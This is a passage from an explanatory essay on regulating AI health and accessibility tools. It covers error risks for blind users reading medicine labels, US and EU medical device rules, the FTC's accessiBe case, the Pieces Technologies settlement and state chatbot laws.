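Some failures are hard for anyone to notice, including sighted users of a specialised medical product. Many people with diabetes wear Dexcom glucose monitors, which send an alarm to a phone when blood sugar reaches a dangerous level. Shew writes that during an outage in 2019, users heard nothing from the company for many hours. People can check a reading they doubt with a finger-prick test, but they have little reason to check when no alarm sounds.

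### What the user would otherwise have

Captions with some errors are much more useful to a deaf student whose school provides no others than to a hearing student who can listen to the lecture. But many people without disabilities also lack alternatives, including some in KFF's first poll who turned to AI because they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. The American Medical Association (2026) advises patients to use AI to learn and to prepare for a visit, but not to rely on it for emergencies, diagnosis or treatment decisions, which is sensible advice for people who can get an appointment.

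Alternatives can also disappear because the tool exists. If a school cancels its captioning service because students have free apps, the apps become more necessary, but the students are no better off. A lack of alternatives can therefore justify a student's use of an app without justifying the school's decision to cancel the service.

### One medicine label, two readers

Suppose a blind woman and a sighted man each photograph the same bottle of tablets and ask ChatGPT for the dose. The label gives 100 mg, but ChatGPT answers 200 mg.

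| Dividing line | Blind woman | Sighted man |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | General | General |
| Type of product | General | General |
| Training | Experienced with image apps, but not medically trained | Not medically trained |
| Can check the dose | Only with another tool or person | Yes, by reading the label |
| Would otherwise have | A volunteer, a pharmacist or a guess | His own eyes |

The two cases hardly differ in model, product or user training. If the user switched to Be My AI, it might make the same mistake because it also runs on an OpenAI model. The main advantage would be the option to call a volunteer.

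People who can check an answer act on far fewer errors. Suppose ChatGPT misreads 100 of 1,000 such labels. If the man compares each answer with the bottle and notices 95 of the errors, he acts on five. If the woman notices only the 20 that are wildly implausible, she acts on 80. If a better model made half as many errors, she would still act on about 40.

Their alternatives differ just as much. The man gains almost nothing from asking, because he can read the dose himself. The woman may gain a lot. But if a wrong dose does 20 times as much harm as a right answer does good, more than 95% of the answers she acts on have to be right for them to do more good than harm. In this example, only about 92% are right (900 of 980). She would do better to call a volunteer or pharmacist about medicines and use ChatGPT only for things like soup tins.

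If the man has left his glasses at home, or can't read the language on the label, he is in much the same position as she is. The difference also mostly disappears if they both ask whether the tablets are safe to take with another medicine. If the label doesn't mention that medicine, he can't use the label to check ChatGPT's answer, and both of them should ask a pharmacist.

In a case described by Digital Health Insights (2026), a journalist's pills looked different from usual, although the label was correct. ChatGPT confidently identified them from a photograph as ibuprofen 800 mg, but the prescription was for citalopram, an antidepressant. Knowing the prescription was a more useful check than sight, because it let the journalist notice the mismatch. A blind person would also have known what they had been prescribed, and could have felt that the pills were round instead of oblong. Either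 person would have had good reason to call the pharmacy before taking one.

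## How laws and regulators draw the line

American and European device law both start from a product's intended use, which is the purpose its maker declares. Two apps that run on the same model can therefore fall under different rules, and an app can move from one set of rules to another when its maker rewrites the advertising. Advertising law applies whether or not the product is a medical device. Several American states also passed laws specifically about chatbots in 2025.

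### Intended use

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), shows how much depends on the wording of a claim. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that teaches breathing exercises. Saying that it helps people manage stress is a wellness claim, and the FDA does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products. If the company instead says the chatbot helps treat an anxiety disorder, that policy no longer applies.

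A disclaimer alone doesn't keep a product under the wellness policy, because the FDA also considers the product's advertising, interface and functions. Under the policy, a watch can estimate blood pressure for fitness purposes if the maker has validated the numbers, and it can suggest seeing a professional. It cannot name a disease, call a reading abnormal or claim "medical grade" accuracy. The FDA also warns that falling under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. The agency probably hasn't checked a product sold for "wellness".

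The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also relies on the purpose the maker states in the label, instructions and promotional material. Its list of medical purposes includes compensating for a disability, which could cover some assistive technology. According to its preamble, general-purpose software is not a device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting.

### Advice to clinicians and advice to patients

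In 2016 the US Congress removed some software for clinicians from the definition of a device. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
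- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A program that reads a doctor's typed notes and suggests possible diagnoses can therefore be exempt from device regulation if its suggestions are explained well enough. If it gives the same suggestions to the patient, it is a device. A program that sounds an alarm for sepsis, such as Epic's sepsis model, is also a device, because staff have little time to check the alarm.

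Photographs can count as medical images even if they were not taken for a medical purpose. If someone uploads a holiday snapshot to an app that assesses moles, the app is analysing a medical image.

The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives clinicians one recommendation instead of a list, as long as only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. This policy covers software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack, but not software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

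Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA changed its guidance, which it first revised on January 6, 2026. The law firm Covington (2026) does not consider the changes a fundamental deregulatory shift. Another firm, Sheppard Mullin, sees a significant shift in the FDA's approach to health technology in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), and notes that the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA issued the wellness and decision support documents without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Covington's view seems more accurate for decision support, since the four conditions come from the statute and still apply.

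The fourth condition assumes that clinicians who can check a recommendation will do so. The FDA recognises that people rely too much on automated suggestions, especially when hurried, which is one reason it keeps urgent uses under device rules. But clinical officers in Kenya often followed potentially harmful advice in ordinary primary care visits. A good explanation may be too weak a safeguard even when clinicians have time to read it.

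### The European rules

The EU has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Under Rule 11 of the 2017 regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, the second of four risk classes. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before sale.

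The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties. An AI device that needs a notified body's assessment counts as "high-risk", so its maker must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. The act also lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk.

As adopted in 2024, the act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest. The following month it proposed changing what a maker has to show, by loosening Rule 11 and no longer applying most of the high-risk duties directly to medical devices.

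### Three products compared

| | Mammography reader | Consumer health chatbot | Image description app |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A device, because it analyses medical images | A device if intended to advise patients on diagnosis or treatment | Possibly a device if sold to compensate for blindness |
| European Union | A device in class IIa or higher | A device in class IIa or higher if intended for diagnosis | Possibly a device, probably in class I |
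| Evidence before sale | Tests of the software and of radiologists using it (US); a clinical evaluation that a notified body checks (EU) | Clinical evidence if it is a device; none under device law if it is not | No FDA review if it counts as an electronic vision aid; the maker's own assessment in EU class I; none under device law if it is not a device |

The mammography software has to meet the highest standard. For software that both finds and assesses suspicious areas, the FDA requires evidence that radiologists perform better with it, which is more informative than a score for the software alone. Neither regulator requires a trial that measures patient outcomes, as MASAI did. European law generally doesn't require makers of such software to publish their clinical evidence, which helps explain why van Leeuwen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed evidence for most of the radiology products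 they checked.

Health chatbots are the hardest products to classify. In its terms, OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, but the product will assess whether a complaint is an emergency or minor if a user asks. American regulators can infer intended use from advertising and circumstances as well as from a company's terms, so the disclaimer alone does not determine whether ChatGPT Health is a medical device. If regulators treated it as a triage device, the most relevant evidence would be whether people who used it chose the right level of care. Device law does not require a study of this as long as regulators accept the disclaimer.

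The FDA says that products intended to restore a function impaired by disease, such as an artificial leg, might be medical devices. An older FDA regulation covers electronic vision aids, which turn images into sound or touch for blind people, and exempts them from review before sale. An image-description app such as Be My AI resembles these aids, although the FDA wrote the regulation long before apps could answer questions. Light regulation makes sense for reading soup tins, but it would leave no regulator checking how often such an app misreads a dose, even though reading caused the most errors in the two-week diary study.

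The app's legal position could also depend on what the user asks. When it reads "100 mg" aloud from a bottle, it gives a blind woman the same information a sighted person has. But if she asks whether she can safely take the tablets with another medicine, the answer is advice to a patient, and software intended to give such advice is a device under the decision support guidance.

### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

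On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper does not set new policy, according to MedTech Dive. The law firm Katten (2026) says the agency proposes to judge a device's risk by the clinical stakes of its output and by how independently it acts. A tool that drafts a summary for a doctor to edit would rank low on independence, and one that orders treatment would rank high.

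The FDA is also considering a competence test inspired by how doctors are licensed. A device would first be tested on benchmarks, and its maker would then confirm the results in clinical use. The second stage matters more, because a model that passes an exam may lack the other skills expected of a person who passes it. In the Oxford experiment, a model's exam score poorly predicted how well people did when they used it.

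Many of these devices run on another company's model, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that these model developers vary in how much they disclose. The FDA suggests they could voluntarily give it confidential files. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to the maker of a gel capsule telling the FDA its ingredients without revealing them to the drug company. The files would be useful if a new version of a model performed worse for some users, as Whisper's did for people with impaired speech. But because submission would be voluntary, the companies with the most to hide might not submit files.

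The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In early November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency still planned to develop a policy.

### Evidence before the claim

A product that is not regulated as a medical device is still subject to advertising law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. If a company advertises that its app reads 99% of medicine labels correctly without having tested it, the company breaks this rule even if a later test confirms the figure.

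How much evidence a company needs to support an advertising claim depends partly on what happens if the claim is false, what consumers gain if it is true, and what the evidence would cost. The evidence also has to match what the advertisement leads people to believe. For example, an AI tool's score on clear, well-framed photographs would not support a claim about how well it works on the photographs blind people take.

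### The accessiBe case

In 2025 the FTC applied this rule to an AI accessibility product. Since 2019 accessiBe had sold accessWidget, a plug-in that it claimed could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). This international standard requires, for example, that a site work without a mouse and that images have text descriptions for screen readers. The company claimed that one line of code would meet 30% of the requirements immediately and that its AI would meet the other 70% within 48 hours. It also promised to rescan the site every 24 hours to keep it compliant. Most customers bought the standard plan, which cost $490 a year.

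The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that many websites with accessWidget still had serious barriers:

- A screen reader described filet mignon and bison as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate".
- On a site selling e-books, the code hid the pictures of featured books from blind visitors.
- Some reservation forms trapped keyboard users, who could not move to another month.
- In a mortgage calculator, a screen reader read a 20% down payment as "text".

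A website meets the usual level of the standard only if every part of it satisfies every relevant requirement, so one serious failure makes it non-compliant. These examples can't show how common the failures were. The allegation that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the websites they tested is more damaging because, if it is true, the company was advertising a claim it had evidence against.

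accessWidget also did not fix documents, audio or video unless the customer bought additional services. Nor did it fix pages on other companies' sites, so a blind shopper might be able to choose a product but not pay for it. The FTC alleges that accessiBe mentioned these limits, if at all, in places such as its terms of service and blog posts.

The complaint also accuses accessiBe of disguising advertisements as independent reviews. The company paid the website Webdesigner Depot $1,900 for a review and approved the text before publication. Webdesigner Depot disclosed the partnership only after readers objected, and did so in small print at the end of the review. In some cases accessiBe, or people working for it, asked publishers to leave out the word "sponsored" or similar labels.

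accessiBe settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The Marcus, in *AI Company Required to Pay $1 Million*, account records a 5–0 vote for the proposed settlement in January 2025. After a period of public comment, the commissioners approved the final order 3–0, according to the FTC, and issued it on April 21.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires accessiBe to pay $1 million. The company may still sell accessWidget, but it may claim that the product makes any website compliant only if it already has tests or other evidence that qualified people produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. It must also keep any tests and complaints that contradict the claim until five years after it last makes the claim. The order lasts at least 20 years.

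The businesses that bought accessWidget mostly didn't rely on it to use their own sites. A sighted restaurant owner would have little reason to notice that a screen reader misread the menu, but blind customers would notice immediately. Roselli (2025), in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, says the FTC's finding may not have surprised many disabled people, because tools to block accessWidget already existed. The FTC's order provides for refunds to purchasers and subscribers, but not for payments to disabled people who couldn't use the sites. Testing accessWidget with disabled users before advertising it would have protected both the buyers and the disabled people who visited their sites.

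### Pieces Technologies and its error rates

Texas used a similar approach against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold AI software to summarise patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that its error rates were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

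The two sides settled in September 2024, without a fine. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its rate accurately. For five years, if Pieces advertises such a measure, it must either explain what the measure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor check the product's performance. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

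A rate of 1 in 100,000 is very hard to establish. Even if reviewers found no severe hallucinations, they would need to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below that. They would also have to compare each summary with the patient's record to catch every severe error. The rate also depends on what counts as a severe hallucination. If a summary leaves out an allergy, a company that counts only invented statements could report no hallucination, though the omission might kill the patient. The duty to define the measure may therefore help hospitals more than a fine would have.

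### State laws on companion and therapy chatbots

In response to reports of suicides and of chatbots posing as therapists, legislators passed laws that apply whether or not a product is a medical device. California, Illinois and Utah passed such laws in 2025, each drawing the line differently.

| | Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help; video-game bots limited to the game; simple voice assistants |
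| Illinois, HB 1806 | Therapy offered to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy |
| Utah, HB 452 | Chatbots that hold therapy-like conversations and that the supplier presents, or a reasonable person would see, as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition | Tools that offer only scripted material, such as guided meditation, or only connect people with a human therapist |

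California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so a maker can't avoid the law just by declaring a different purpose. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because many people use it for company and it can remember earlier conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

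Illinois goes much further and can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapy with clients.

Neither California's nor Illinois's law has a general exemption for medical devices or assistive technology. An app that only answers questions about photographs probably falls outside California's definition because it doesn't sustain a relationship. A communication device that speaks the user's own words has even less in common with a companion chatbot. But Google's Guided Vision mode is part of Gemini, a general chatbot, so blind people who use it will be using a regulated product if California's law covers Gemini.

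Requiring a crisis procedure and a notice that the user is talking to AI should burden disabled users little, because neither makes a label harder to read. Repeated reminders that it is AI could annoy a blind teenager who keeps the camera on all day, but an operator could make them short. A law that required chatbots to refuse to discuss whole subjects, or to verify identity with a form that screen readers couldn't use, would be much worse for disabled people.

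### Objections and replies

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly designed device rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It supports the FDA's idea of judging risk by autonomy and by the consequences of an error, but argues that software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device should stay outside the rules. Delay is a reasonable concern, particularly for small companies making tools for rare disabilities. But it is a better reason to match the required evidence to the risk than to require none, and the exemption for electronic vision aids shows that device law can already do this.

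Regulators also have to decide who should check that these tools are safe and work well. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This seems right for a model's general error rate, which no single clinic can measure well. But a hospital still needs to test the tool on its own patients, since Epic's updated sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds at different sites.

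Disabled people may also be missing from the tests. Ruttenberg (2026), in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, objects that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't mention neurodivergent users. An autistic patient may describe pain in a way that was rare in a model's training data, and an average score would hide the resulting errors, much as it hides poor speech recognition for people with severe dysarthria.

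Chatbot laws can also cut off access to useful tools. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots. He argued that the stricter bill's restrictions were so broad they might amount to a total ban for minors. Such a ban could have taken general-purpose chatbots away from disabled students who use them to break assignments into steps.

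The same objection applies more strongly to Illinois. A company that shows in a good trial that its therapy chatbot helps people still can't offer it there without a licensed professional. A general chatbot that makes no claim to provide therapy can probably keep answering the same users' questions about depression with no trial at all. Supporters can reply that an unlicensed human can't offer therapy either, however talented, and that a person in crisis is badly placed to judge a product's evidence. Those are reasons to require strong evidence, but not to disregard it when a company has it. Exempting products that the FDA has authorised for treatment would keep the protection and allow tested tools.

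Other critics think device law leaves too much out. A company that openly builds a diagnostic chatbot has to produce clinical evidence, while one that offers a general chatbot and disclaims diagnosis does not, even if far more people ask the general chatbot about chest pain. This gives companies a reason to keep their stated purpose vague. Defenders of the intended-use test can reply that without it, a search engine or even a notebook might become a medical device whenever somebody used it for their health. They can also argue that no agency could review every question people ask a chatbot.

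That reply works for a product that people occasionally use for health, but it is much weaker for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI built and named for that purpose. Regulators could require evidence on a few predictable and dangerous tasks, such as recognising emergencies and responding to suicidal users, without reviewing every possible conversation. They could require the same evidence for any chatbot that a company promotes for health, regardless of its terms on diagnosis.
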